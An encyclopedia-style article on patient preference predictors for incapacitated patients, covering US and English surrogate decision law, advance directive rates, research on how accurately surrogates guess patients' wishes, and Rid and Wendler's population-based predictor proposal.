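# Patient preference predictors: forecasting what incapacitated patients would choose

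## How treatment decisions are made for patients who cannot decide

A patient preference predictor is a proposed tool that estimates which treatment a patient would choose if they could still decide. Bioethicists developed the idea for the common hospital situation in which doctors need a treatment decision, the patient cannot make one, and nobody knows for certain what the patient would have wanted. Most versions of the proposal would give the estimate to relatives and clinicians as additional evidence and leave the decision with them.

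Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, begin with a case of this kind. S, a married woman of 26, collapses at home in cardiac arrest. She survives, but lack of oxygen has severely injured her brain. Six months later, after hospital care and rehabilitation, she has recovered very little, and her doctors diagnose a persistent vegetative state, in which a person has reflexes but shows no significant sign of thought or awareness. She depends on artificial nutrition and hydration, and the staff ask her family whether to continue it or to withdraw it and allow her to die. S left no written instructions, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. The case resembles that of Terri Schiavo, whose husband and parents fought over her feeding tube in Florida, in a dispute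 that drew in state and then national politicians.

### Who decides, and by what standard

Capacity is the ability to take in the information relevant to a medical decision, weigh it and communicate a choice. It is specific to each decision, so a patient with moderate dementia may be able to decide about a vaccination but not about heart surgery. S lacks capacity for every decision, but she was a competent adult with views of her own until the morning she collapsed. A newborn baby, by contrast, has never had any preferences about treatment for others to follow.

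A competent person can prepare for such a situation with an advance directive, which may record treatment wishes (often called a living will), name someone to decide, or do both. If the patient has named nobody, most US states assign a surrogate from a ranked list of relationships, as Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler describe in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). Utah Code's *Default surrogate* (2025), in force since January 2026, is one example. It lists classes of people in descending order of priority and allows a default surrogate to act only if no appointed agent or authorised guardian is reasonably available. Such lists usually place a spouse above parents, so in much of the United States S's husband would hold the legal authority.

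US law generally requires surrogates such as S's husband to apply substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen rather than what they themselves would prefer. In an example from Shalowitz and colleagues, a surrogate deciding about dialysis for a comatose patient should try to work out what that patient would have decided in those circumstances. The usual justification is that this respects the patient's former autonomy by tying the decision to values the person held when last able to act on them. S's parents could accept this standard and still say that her husband has misjudged what she would choose, since the hierarchy makes him the decision-maker without giving him any further evidence about her.

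The best-interests standard tells the decision-maker to choose what is best for the patient overall. In the United States it is commonly the fallback when nobody can establish what the patient would have chosen. It works well enough when one treatment is plainly better. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that in many cases no option is medically superior, and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh, for example, a longer life against its quality. They add that changing the standard does not remove the uncertainty, because the patient still cannot say what they would prefer. In S's case, asking whether continued feeding is in her interests soon leads back to what she thought about living in such a state.

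### How the law came to this

The American rules grew out of cases much like hers. *In Re Quinlan*, which the New Jersey Supreme Court decided in 1976, concerned Karen Quinlan, a 22-year-old woman in a coma on a respirator. Her father asked for authority to have it withdrawn, and her doctors refused. The court held that her right of privacy included a right to refuse the treatment, but she could not exercise that right herself. The court found that her friends' testimony about earlier conversations with her carried too little weight to establish her choice. It nevertheless allowed her guardian and family to give "their best judgment" about whether she would refuse. Withdrawal also required her doctors to conclude that she had no reasonable possibility of returning to a conscious state, and a hospital ethics committee to agree.

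The judges wrote that society should accept the family's conclusion because the overwhelming majority of its members would make the same choice for themselves or for those closest to them. They had set aside the evidence about Karen Quinlan in particular and drew support from a belief about people in general, without a survey to cite. A population predictor would make essentially the same inference, but from data.

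Missouri applied a stricter standard to Nancy Cruzan, who had been in a persistent vegetative state since a car crash in 1983 and whose case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990). Her parents asked the hospital to stop her tube feeding, but the staff refused to do so without a court's approval. The trial court approved the request because Cruzan had told a housemate at age 25 that if sick or injured, she would not want to go on living unless she could live at least halfway normally. Missouri's highest court reversed the decision, finding her remarks unreliable as evidence of her intent. It required either compliance with the formalities of the state's living-will statute or clear and convincing evidence of her wishes, a standard well above the ordinary one in civil cases.

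The U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution permits a state to require this standard of proof. Its main argument was that a wrong decision to continue treatment leaves things as they are, and later events may correct it or reduce its harm, but a wrong decision to withdraw treatment cannot be corrected. One weakness of this argument is that a mistaken decision to continue treatment might have lasted for decades, since medical experts had testified that Cruzan could live another thirty years. The majority conceded that Missouri's rule may have frustrated wishes she had not fully expressed. It also held that a state need not accept the substituted judgment of close relatives without substantial proof that their views reflect the patient's own.

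The two families brought rather similar evidence, a young woman's remarks to friends, and got opposite outcomes. Because *Cruzan* permits the strict rule but doesn't require it, what a family must prove still depends on the state where the patient is being treated. In Oklahoma, for example, a new law clarifies that nobody may withhold the food and liquids necessary to sustain life unless the patient specifically directed it in an advance directive, according to *Oklahoma Enacts Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2026). On that description, a patient in S's position would continue to receive nutrition in Oklahoma even if her husband and parents agreed that she would have refused it.

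Congress responded to the shortage of evidence by encouraging people to write their wishes down. The Patient Self-Determination Act of 1990 requires hospitals, nursing homes, hospices and other providers that take Medicare or Medicaid money to follow set procedures on advance directives (Congressional Research Service, 2016). The current regulation, *Requirements for providers* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires hospitals to give adult patients written information about their rights at admission and to note prominently in the record whether they have a directive. A hospital may not make care conditional on having one. These rules do little for someone who arrives as S did. If a patient is unconscious at admission, staff may give the information to the family, and they must give it to the patient if he or she recovers.

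State law sets the remaining rules, which continue to change. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model statute that the commission recommends to every state, replaced a 1993 version. *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025) reports that Delaware enacted the revised act first and Utah second, and that the revision accommodates electronic directives and updates the ranking of default surrogates to reflect changes in family arrangements.

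England starts from the other standard. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone who decides for an adult without capacity must decide in that person's best interests, which include more than medical benefit. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, as far as these can reasonably be established, and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence the person's choice. Where practicable, the decision-maker must also consult those close to the patient. A valid and applicable advance refusal of treatment binds the doctors. Relatives have no power to decide merely because they are relatives. In England, the decision-maker would consult S's husband and her parents on the same footing, and the Court of Protection could settle the disagreement if it persisted.

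Substituted judgment and England's best-interests standard therefore differ less than their names suggest. Evidence of what the patient would have wanted is supposed to determine the outcome under substituted judgment, while in England it is one consideration among several, often a weighty one. Both standards require that evidence, and a prediction would be a new form of it, although how much legal weight it could carry is a separate question.

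### How many people have an advance directive, and why it may not help

In a Pew Research Center survey of 8,750 American adults in September 2025, 31 per cent said they had a living will or advance directive (Lin and Horowitz, 2025, *Experiences with estate planning and discussing end-of-life preferences*). LAist reported an earlier analysis of 150 studies published between 2011 and 2016, which covered nearly 800,000 people and found that 37 per cent had completed some kind of directive. These figures show no sign of growth, but the two samples differ too much to prove a decline.

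Older people are more likely to have a directive. In the Pew survey, about a third or fewer of adults under 60 have one, compared with 44 per cent of those in their sixties, 64 per cent of those in their seventies and about eight in ten of those aged 80 or over. Most people who lose capacity near the end of life are old, so the national average understates how many of them have a directive. It is a much better guide for younger people like S. Directives are also more common among people with higher incomes. Among Americans aged 70 and over, 78 per cent of those with upper incomes have one, compared with 59 per cent of those with lower incomes.

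Completion rates elsewhere vary widely. *Determinants of advance-directive completion for end-of-life preparedness among older Korean adults* reports an overall rate of 11.1 per cent, ranging from 7.7 per cent among people with no formal education to 20.9 per cent among those with a college education. In Germany, more than a third of respondents to a representative survey had drafted a directive, according to *To bill or not to bill*, a study of nursing homes there.

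Many more people talk about their wishes than sign anything. Two-thirds of American parents aged 65 and over told Pew that they had shared their wishes for medical care with their adult children. Among adults under 65 with a parent of that age, only half said a parent had done so. The two groups do not come from the same families, so the gap may have several explanations. One possibility is that parents and children remember their conversations differently. *Quinlan* and *Cruzan* both show that courts may give little weight to a remembered conversation.

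A signed directive has difficulties of its own. Shalowitz and colleagues observe that no directive, however detailed, gives clear instructions for every clinical situation. Suppose a woman writes that she wants no machines if there is no hope. Five years later she has pneumonia on top of early dementia, and her doctors think a week on a ventilator would probably get her home, in a somewhat worse state than before. Her instruction does not cover this situation, and a longer document would still leave others uncovered. People writing directives also have to judge treatments they have never experienced. Earp and colleagues note that people often lack knowledge, or have mistaken ideas, about future medical possibilities and what these would mean in practice, and that decisions about one's own dying are a heavy psychological burden.

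Directives also age, and the German ones were six years old on average. Most of the people who wrote them had relied solely on material from the internet, and only about a quarter had sought help from a lawyer or a physician. Even a well-drafted directive may be missing from the ward when it is needed, or doctors may not follow it. Supporters of advance care planning, the conversations and documents that prepare for incapacity, believe better practice can fix some of these problems, though researchers dispute how much planning achieves.

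### What a preference predictor would add

When a patient has no advance directive, or the directive does not fit the situation, a surrogate decides. Surrogates often have to guess what the patient would want, often guess wrongly, and may find the responsibility distressing. Preference predictors are meant to improve on that guess. A predictor uses information about the patient and the medical situation, including the condition, the likely outcome and the treatment on offer, to estimate which option the patient would choose. Preferably, it also indicates how certain the estimate is.

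A population predictor (PPP) infers what a patient would choose from the stated choices of people with similar characteristics, such as age and gender. A personalised predictor (P4) uses data from or about the individual patient, such as emails, health records or questionnaire answers. It usually relies on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate new text.

A population predictor and a personalised one may disagree. Earp and colleagues imagine a case in which a population predictor indicates that most young women of S's age and background would not want tube feeding in her condition, while a model trained on her own writing and recorded behaviour predicts a high chance that she would want it to continue. Her family would then have a third and a fourth opinion to consider, and would have to decide which deserves more trust.

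There are five main positions on predicting patients' preferences. Rid and Wendler are the best-known proponents of a predictor that uses population data, and they examine its feasibility in *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (2014). Earp and colleagues propose building a language model of the individual patient. Some philosophers reject prediction, at least from population data, because they think that even a correct inference can fail to respect a person's autonomy. Others would leave the choice to the family because they think accuracy is only part of what makes relatives the right people to decide. Still others would focus on finding and recording the patient's own words. The positions overlap to some extent, and Rid and Wendler also co-authored the proposal for a personalised predictor.

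## How accurately families predict what patients want

The case for a preference predictor depends partly on how often relatives guess wrong. Researchers have measured this for more than thirty years, nearly always in the same way. They describe a medical situation to someone who still has capacity and ask which treatment that person would want. Separately, they ask the person's surrogate to predict the answer. Predictive accuracy is the share of cases in which the two match.

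Shalowitz and colleagues reproduce a typical scenario. The patient has been in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine for a few months after a major stroke, and the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. Real patients say whether they would want the doctor to try to revive them if their heart stopped in that situation, and their surrogates predict their answers. Researchers rely on imagined cases like this because an unconscious patient cannot tell anyone whether a real decision was the right one.

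### What the reviews found

The best-known estimate is that surrogates correctly predict what patients want 68 per cent of the time. It comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006), a systematic review that found 16 studies using this method. Together, the studies put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and collected 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90 per cent of the scenarios concerned treatment necessary to save or sustain life, so the figure may not hold for more ordinary decisions.

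The review also tested the two most often recommended remedies, and neither improved accuracy. Surrogates chosen by patients predicted no better than next of kin, and surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences beforehand predicted no better than those who had not. Asking doctors instead would not help either, since several studies found them less accurate than relatives. The review concluded that surrogates' ability to predict cannot justify relying on them. *Substituted Judgment* (Torke, Alexander and Lantos, 2008) went further and argued that the evidence leaves the standard itself without a sound moral basis.

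More recent work gives a similar average. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 articles and found a median accuracy of 71 per cent, with about half of the studies between 64 and 75 per cent. The median is rough because it gives a study of 14 pairs the same weight as a study of 2,750, and it mixes predictions of treatment choices with other measures, such as whether surrogates knew which values mattered to the patient. Accuracy also varies widely with the scenario. In Bravo's 2017 study of 235 pairs, surrogates were right 71 per cent of the time about severe dementia and 36 per cent about stroke. In Smucker's 2000 study, accuracy reached 99 per cent, but only for treatment in the patient's current health.

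The two reviews disagree about whether talking about preferences helps surrogates predict them. Clayton and colleagues identify five articles in which some form of advance care planning was associated with better prediction. Three of the five date from the 1990s, so newer evidence is not the main reason for the disagreement. The largest of those three, Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 pairs, found that the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had spoken to the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care. For a surrogate who would otherwise be right 60 per cent of the time, this would mean being right about 74 per cent of the time. But Moorman's 2008 study of 2,750 pairs found that although surrogates were less often unsure when the patient had discussed their preferences with someone, no type or amount of planning reduced the odds of a wrong answer.

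Families who talk in detail about dying may also know each other better in other ways, so Sulmasy's result does not establish that the conversation itself improved the predictions. The result also concerns only detailed conversations, and a remark about not wanting to end up on machines would give a surrogate little help with most of these scenarios. A reasonable guess is that detailed conversations help somewhat and vague ones hardly at all.

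### What 68 per cent is worth

Surrogates' 68 per cent accuracy should be judged against what a stranger could achieve knowing only the base rate, the share of all patients who want a treatment. If 70 out of 100 patients want resuscitation, a stranger who predicts yes for every patient will be right 70 times, slightly more often than a surrogate with 68 per cent accuracy.

The surrogate may nevertheless know something that the stranger does not. Suppose the surrogates of these 100 patients also say yes 70 times, and are right in 68 cases. The answers must then divide as follows:

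| | Patient wants resuscitation | Patient refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate says yes | 54 | 16 |
| Surrogate says no | 16 | 14 |

The stranger never identifies a refusal, while the surrogates identify 14 of the 30. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, takes this difference into account by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the two sets of answers were unrelated. Surrogates who said yes to 70 patients picked at random would match a yes in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of cases and a no in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent, for a total of 58 per cent. Kappa is the surrogates' improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible: (0.68 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.24. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance.

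The table also shows how much weight a surrogate's answer should carry if only accuracy matters. When the surrogate says no to resuscitation, the patient would have refused it in 14 of 30 cases, or 47 per cent. This is well above the 30 per cent of patients who refuse overall, so the surrogate's answer is evidence of what the patient wants. But the patient is still slightly more likely to want resuscitation than to refuse it.

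These numbers are invented, but real data can look similar. Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in a study also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients and their companions in a Michigan emergency department. None of the patients had come in with a stroke, and the researchers asked what the patients would want if they had one. Each of the four scenarios offered a different pair of options. The published counts let us calculate how a stranger would have scored by always giving the patients' most common answer.

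| Options in the scenario | Surrogate and patient agreed | Always giving the commonest answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug, or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Clot-dissolving drug, or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Clot-dissolving drug, or a standard randomised trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
| Clot-dissolving drug, or a trial that shifts patients towards the better-performing treatment | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

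The stranger predicts patients' choices more accurately than the surrogates in every scenario, but only by knowing the most common answer in advance, which in practice would require a survey. The study's design may have lowered the surrogates' accuracy. They heard the questions in the same wording as the patients and then rated how certain they were that the patient had made the same choice, so some may have given their own preferences instead of predicting the patient's.

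Bryant and colleagues caution against reading too much into the low kappas. When almost everyone gives the same answer, agreement by chance is already so high that a handful of mismatches brings kappa close to zero, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. The researchers also calculated Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement in such lopsided cases. For the first scenario it was 0.96, which is nearly perfect. As AC1 indicates, surrogates in that scenario would very rarely have chosen the wrong treatment. But five of the 200 patients would have refused the drug, and the surrogates identified only one of them. The low kappa is therefore more informative if the purpose of asking a relative is to find the patient who differs from most people.

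Surrogates were right in 68 per cent of nearly 20,000 answers, which is clearly better than the 50 per cent a coin toss would score on questions with two options. The claim in some papers that surrogates do little better than chance is therefore wrong as a general statement if chance means a coin toss, though it is accurate for a few scenarios, such as the last one in Bryant's study. The claim is nearer the truth if chance means answers unrelated to the patient's but given in the same proportions, since the surrogates in the invented example gain only ten percentage points over that. Surrogates may not even beat the base rate. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), a survey of older Swiss couples, found that 81 per cent of partners were right on a question to which nearly 95 per cent of people gave the same answer.

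The pooled figure of 68 per cent does not show how surrogates compare with the base rate, because it combines scenarios in which nearly everyone agrees with others in which people are divided. In 2007, Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a simple rule about what most Americans want, scenario by scenario where there was enough data, and found that the rule did as well as the surrogates.

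### Why surrogates make mistakes

Surrogates commonly make the error of projection, assuming that the patient wants what they themselves would want. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partner, and to predict what their partner would decide. Participants predicted that their partner would decide much as they would.

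Projection has some merit. In the example above, where 70 per cent of people want resuscitation, surrogates who reported their own wishes would match randomly chosen strangers 58 per cent of the time. Couples tend to resemble each other more than strangers do, so a husband who consults only his own feelings about his wife's treatment could well be right 60 to 70 per cent of the time. But his accuracy would reflect how alike they are, and he would be wrong whenever their wishes differed.

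The same three researchers looked at the reasons more closely in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020). The surrogates in that study believed they ought to follow their partner's wishes, but could not entirely put their own aside. The researchers suggest that some apparent mistakes come from different attitudes to risk. For example, a wife may know that her husband dreads disability and still disagree with him about whether a one-in-ten chance of recovery is worth taking.

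Surrogates also misjudge how the patient would experience an illness. In Bravo's study, surrogates predicted less accurately the more their ratings of quality of life in a given condition differed from the patient's. Several of the dementia studies that Clayton and colleagues review found that carers underestimated how much certain things, such as not being a burden, mattered to the person they looked after. Sometimes surrogates have trouble picturing the condition. Volandes showed one group of surrogates a video of a patient with advanced dementia and gave another group only a verbal description. Everyone who saw the video predicted correctly, compared with a third of the others. With just 14 pairs and three options for care, the study was too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but it suggests that some errors come from misunderstanding the illness rather than the patient.

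Experience with life-sustaining treatment does not necessarily make surrogates more accurate. In Sulmasy's 1998 study, surrogates with such experience had less than half the odds of predicting correctly that other surrogates had. The study offers no obvious explanation, though a vivid memory of one person's death could easily distract a surrogate from what they know about another person.

Some surrogates don't try to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, a study of whether a patient's life story helps surrogates, cites a survey in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a systematic review in which accuracy improved when researchers told relatives to use substituted judgment. Five of the 26 experienced surrogates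 in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* said they decided based on the patient's best interests. Counting such surrogates' answers as failed predictions is a little unfair, although in most of the United States they are legally supposed to predict.

Surrogates do not always err in the same direction. Meier and colleagues cite a study from the COVID-19 pandemic in which surrogates tended to choose more aggressive treatment than the patients wanted. When Bryant and colleagues offered a place in a standard trial, in about two-thirds of the disagreements the patient would have joined and the surrogate declined. A single accuracy figure gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, though a patient might much prefer one to the other.

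It is hard to tell which surrogates to trust. More than 80 per cent of the Swiss respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. They were somewhat more accurate than the rest but still made many mistakes. A study of African-American dialysis patients, which the life-story paper also cites, found that surrogates' confidence had little to do with whether they and the patient agreed about the goals of care. The surrogate's relationship with the patient is a slightly better guide. In Parks's 2011 study of 202 pairs, spouses predicted the patient's answers more accurately than adult children did, and families with little conflict did better than others. The finding about spouses would count a little in favour of S's husband, but there is conflict in her family.

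### Hypothetical cases and changing answers

All these figures measure agreement with what a healthy or at least competent person told a researcher about an imagined illness. Nobody knows how well they apply to real decisions. Shalowitz and colleagues think accuracy may be lower at the bedside, where surrogates are under stress, may be grieving and may find the medical facts harder to take in. Accuracy could also be higher, because a real surrogate can ask the doctors questions, talk to other relatives and take several days to decide, none of which a questionnaire allows. The format of the questions also matters, since surrogates in the systematic review that the life-story paper cites did better when the scenario was extreme and when they had to choose one of the options.

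*When Life Imitates Art* (2014), a chapter on how surrogates make end-of-life decisions, compares these experiments to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which couples try to guess each other's answers. It argues that researchers' interest in whether surrogates "get it right" has kept them from studying how surrogates make decisions. Some defenders of family decision-making think accuracy is the wrong measure. Even people who disagree with them can accept that a quiz leaves out much of what happens in a hospital.

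A further difficulty is that patients may change their own answers. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed the evidence when most studies had asked people only twice, a short time apart. Reviews from that period generally found preferences stable. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reached the opposite conclusion after reviewing 25 later studies, in which 5,711 seriously ill patients answered questions about their goals or treatment preferences two to seven times. In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their answer at least once.

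That definition of change is lenient, because it can count patients whose views have stayed the same. A patient with a settled view might still, through inattention or a passing mood, give the opposite answer one time in ten. If a researcher asks that patient twice, there is an 18 per cent chance that the two answers will differ. If the researcher asks seven times, the chance of at least one difference is 52 per cent. The pattern that Murali and colleagues found partly fits this. Among the 15 studies they rated as good, each additional round of questions was associated with about seven percentage points more patients changing their answer, while the total length of follow-up made no detectable difference. They call the analysis exploratory because it included so few studies.

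This inconsistency probably doesn't explain all the changes in preferences. Murali and colleagues also found that changes were associated with patients' health, emotional state and understanding of their prognosis. For example, patients with heart failure who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to shift towards wanting aggressive care. They also cite a study outside their review that asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their condition and mood. The scoping review *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* found that most research on how older people's preferences develop has involved white people living at home in North America or Europe, so there is less evidence about other groups.

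Patients' changing answers limit how accurate any predictor, human or otherwise, can be. Even a surrogate who perfectly knew the settled view of the patient in the example would match only 90 per cent of that patient's questionnaire answers. Surrogates' 32 per cent error rate in the 2006 review must therefore partly reflect patients' inconsistency, though nobody has measured how much.

In *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, Skolarus, Lin and colleagues compared the answers of nationally representative samples of older Americans in 2012 and 2018 and found that they were much the same overall. Many individuals could still have changed their minds, provided that about as many moved in each direction.

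## The case for predicting from what similar people choose

David Wendler and Annette Rid argue that with the population predictor, more patients would receive the treatment they would have chosen, and relatives would suffer less from having to decide.

The first argument is for people who already accept substituted judgment, which gives surrogates a reason to use the best evidence of what the patient would choose. If relatives are right 68 per cent of the time and a predictor could be right 75 per cent of the time, seven more patients in every hundred would get what they wanted. Relatives already make these predictions from memory and under stress, with no record of how often they have been right. Wendler and Rid would consult a predictor only when nobody knows what the patient wanted and no option is clearly best medically. The surrogate could still reject its answer for a good reason,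 such as a conversation the model had no data about.

The second ground is the emotional burden that deciding places on surrogates. Wendler and Rid (2011), in *Systematic Review*, gathered 40 studies of 2,854 surrogates, more than half of them relatives of the patient. Most had made decisions about the end of life, and researchers usually questioned them months or years later. Making treatment decisions had caused emotional harm to at least a third of surrogates in the 11 quantitative studies, and to many or most in the 29 qualitative studies. Surrogates most often mentioned stress, guilt about their decisions and doubt about whether they had decided correctly. These effects were often substantial and typically lasted months, sometimes years. Nine studies also found benefits for a few surrogates, such as satisfaction at having supported the patient.

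The exact proportion is uncertain because some studies could not separate the strain of deciding from grief, nine had response rates below 50 per cent, and another nine did not report a rate. But the general finding is hard to doubt. According to Rid and Wendler, reducing the burden on their families is one of the main things patients want from the way others decide for them.

It is less clear that a prediction would help. Surrogates in the review often said that knowing which treatment the patient would want made the decision easier, and a 2005 study found less stress among surrogates when the patient had an advance directive. But a directive contains the patient's own instruction, whereas a family given a 70 per cent prediction also learns that there is a 30 per cent chance it is wrong. Rid and Wendler acknowledge this, and add that a prediction might shake the confidence of relatives who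 felt sure, or distress those who believe it is false. They propose a controlled trial to find out.

### The 2007 treatment indicator

Shalowitz and colleagues introduced the idea with the case of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. Nobody knows whether he would want antibiotics. His doctor would enter his condition and characteristics into a computer, which would estimate his answer from the preferences of similar people. If 90 per cent of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that situation, that would be strong evidence that he would too. They called their proposal a "population-based treatment indicator".

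They had no such database, so they tested a much cruder version. Surveys had found that most Americans consider a permanent coma, or a permanent inability to reason, remember or communicate, to be no better than death. In one national survey, 75 per cent of 1,311 adults would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Other research suggested that many Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers even a 1 per cent chance of a state they find acceptable. The researchers combined these findings into one rule:

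- Predict that the patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance that they will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate.
- Predict that the patient does not want it if there is more than a 99 per cent chance that it will leave them permanently unable to do these things.

The rule gives the same answer for everyone with the same prognosis. For S, the young woman in a persistent vegetative state, it would predict refusal if her doctors put her chance of regaining these abilities below 1 per cent, whatever her husband or parents remembered about her. It also turns the finding about 1 per cent chances, which concerned "many" Americans, into a prediction about each of them.

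To test the rule, Shalowitz and colleagues returned to the studies of surrogates' accuracy. They looked for scenarios with published figures for both how often surrogates were right and what share of patients wanted the treatment. They excluded scenarios that did not involve life-saving treatment, failed to describe the treatment or the patient's likely condition afterwards, or described a condition for which they had no data on public opinion. According to Rid and Wendler, the test included 47 scenarios.

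Many of these scenarios gave no numerical prognosis. One described recovery from a coma only as "unlikely", which could mean a chance well above 1 per cent. The researchers decided that the rule would predict refusal when a scenario described the prospects negatively and acceptance when it described them positively. They were therefore partly testing a looser rule, that people want treatment when the outlook sounds good and refuse it when the outlook sounds bad. The studies' results were already published when the researchers made this decision, so hindsight could have influenced it.

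The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates in 78.4 per cent in the same scenarios. Both figures are well above the surrogates' 68 per cent across all the studies. The researchers suspect that the scenarios they could use were easier than the rest, because many concerned the patient's current health or things the public has heard of, such as coma and resuscitation.

This crude rule used only the prognosis, yet overall it was as accurate as the surrogates, who knew the patients. That weakens the argument for relying on relatives because they know the patient best, since in these scenarios greater accuracy was not a reason to ask them.

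Although surrogates and the rule tied overall, one may be more accurate than the other in particular kinds of case. The rule guesses from the base rate, so it does best when nearly everyone agrees. Suppose that surrogates recognise 77 per cent of the patients who want a treatment and 47 per cent of those who refuse it, roughly as in the invented example of 100 patients and resuscitation. If 90 out of 100 patients want the treatment, surrogates will predict about 74 choices correctly and the rule about 90. If only 55 want it, surrogates will predict about 63 correctly and the rule about 55. An equal average over many scenarios could hide differences this large. If it does, that is a reason to rely on the rule where most patients agree and on the family where opinion is divided.

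The result also doesn't show that a better predictor would beat surrogates. Shalowitz and colleagues think one probably would, because adding data about age, religion and other characteristics should improve the indicator, while the usual ways of making surrogates more accurate seem not to work. Two earlier papers had already examined whether such characteristics improve predictions.

### Earlier tests with older patients

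In *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) asked 401 outpatients aged 65 or over whether they would want each of four life-sustaining treatments in nine imagined states of health. Surrogates the patients had chosen answered the same questions. The surrogates were no more accurate than a model that predicted the most common (modal) answer for every patient. Having an advance directive or discussing treatment beforehand made no difference to the surrogates' accuracy.

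The paper suggests using such a model when a patient has no directive, has a vague one, or hasn't named anyone to decide for them. It also suggests using one for patients who were never competent. This use is odd, because a patient who never had any views about treatment has no choice for a model to predict. The model could only predict what other people would want for themselves.

In *Predicting Elderly Outpatients’ Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002) asked older outpatients and their surrogates about four treatments and nine scenarios, three times over two years. The scenarios ranged from the patient's current health to Alzheimer's disease, terminal cancer, stroke and coma. The researchers built a model from the patients' first answers and updated it two years later. Both versions predicted patients' preferences more accurately than surrogates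 did at the time.

The first version of the model contained 27 items. Four treatments in nine scenarios make 36 combinations, so the model apparently left out those on which patients were too divided. If so, it made no prediction in some of the cases where a family would find one most useful. After two years, four of the original items no longer met the researchers' threshold for inclusion and five new ones did. Every change in the most common preferences was towards refusing treatment.

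These results support the full proposal less strongly than they first appear to. Rid and Wendler cite the two papers together as one study of 401 people, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The researchers also tried adding personal characteristics to the models. Age, education and other variables did not noticeably improve the 2000 model, and gender, age and whether the patient had made plans for future care did not change the later model's lead over surrogates.

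Rid and Wendler reply that the patients were too alike for such variables to matter. All were over 65, about 90 per cent were white, about 80 per cent were in good health or better, and roughly 70 per cent were married and 70 per cent Protestant. This is fair, because researchers can't learn much about how young people or Muslims differ from others by studying a group that includes hardly any of them. But it only explains why the characteristics might have failed in this sample, and doesn't show that they would succeed in another.

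### The 2014 proposal

Rid and Wendler would start with a representative survey of adults in a region such as the United States, with 110 to 130 questions. About 83 would cover the respondents' backgrounds and views: their age, income, education, health, social support, religious and political views, attitudes to death, and experience of hospitals and of people who have lost capacity. Six would cover general goals, such as whether to prolong life at the expense of its quality. The remaining 21 to 41 would cover treatment.

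Describing the treatments is the hardest part. Some existing questionnaires name a condition and a procedure, for example Alzheimer's disease and gallbladder surgery, and do not say how the patient is likely to be afterwards. Yet most people would want to know that before anything else. Another, the Willingness to Accept Life-Sustaining Treatment instrument, describes the burden of treatment and its likely outcome. Rid and Wendler prefer it but find it too simple, since it has only two levels of burden and does not mention the patient's mental state when treatment begins. They would specify each scenario by five features:

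| Feature of the scenario | Provisional categories |
|---|---|
| Cognitive impairment before treatment | Moderate, severe, complete or nearly complete |
| Burden and risk of treatment | Low, intermediate, high |
| Condition afterwards | Excellent, good, fair, poor, death |
| Likelihood of that condition | Six levels, from minimal to high, including "uncertain" |
| How long it lasts | Under 1 month, 1–6 months, 6–12 months, a normal lifespan |

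A scenario could include several possible outcomes. For example, respondents might imagine that they are unconscious and that a burdensome treatment offers a good chance of a normal lifespan in good condition, a low chance of six to twelve months in poor condition, and a slight chance of death. Without the treatment, they would receive palliative care and die. Respondents would say whether they wanted the treatment and how strongly, and could object to particular treatments, such as blood transfusions.

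The categories allow millions of combinations, so Rid and Wendler would choose 10 to 20 scenarios that cover the most common and most difficult cases. They would also need to persuade people who dislike thinking about incapacity and death to take the survey. If these people declined to complete the survey as well as an advance directive, the predictor would have the least data about the patients most likely to need it.

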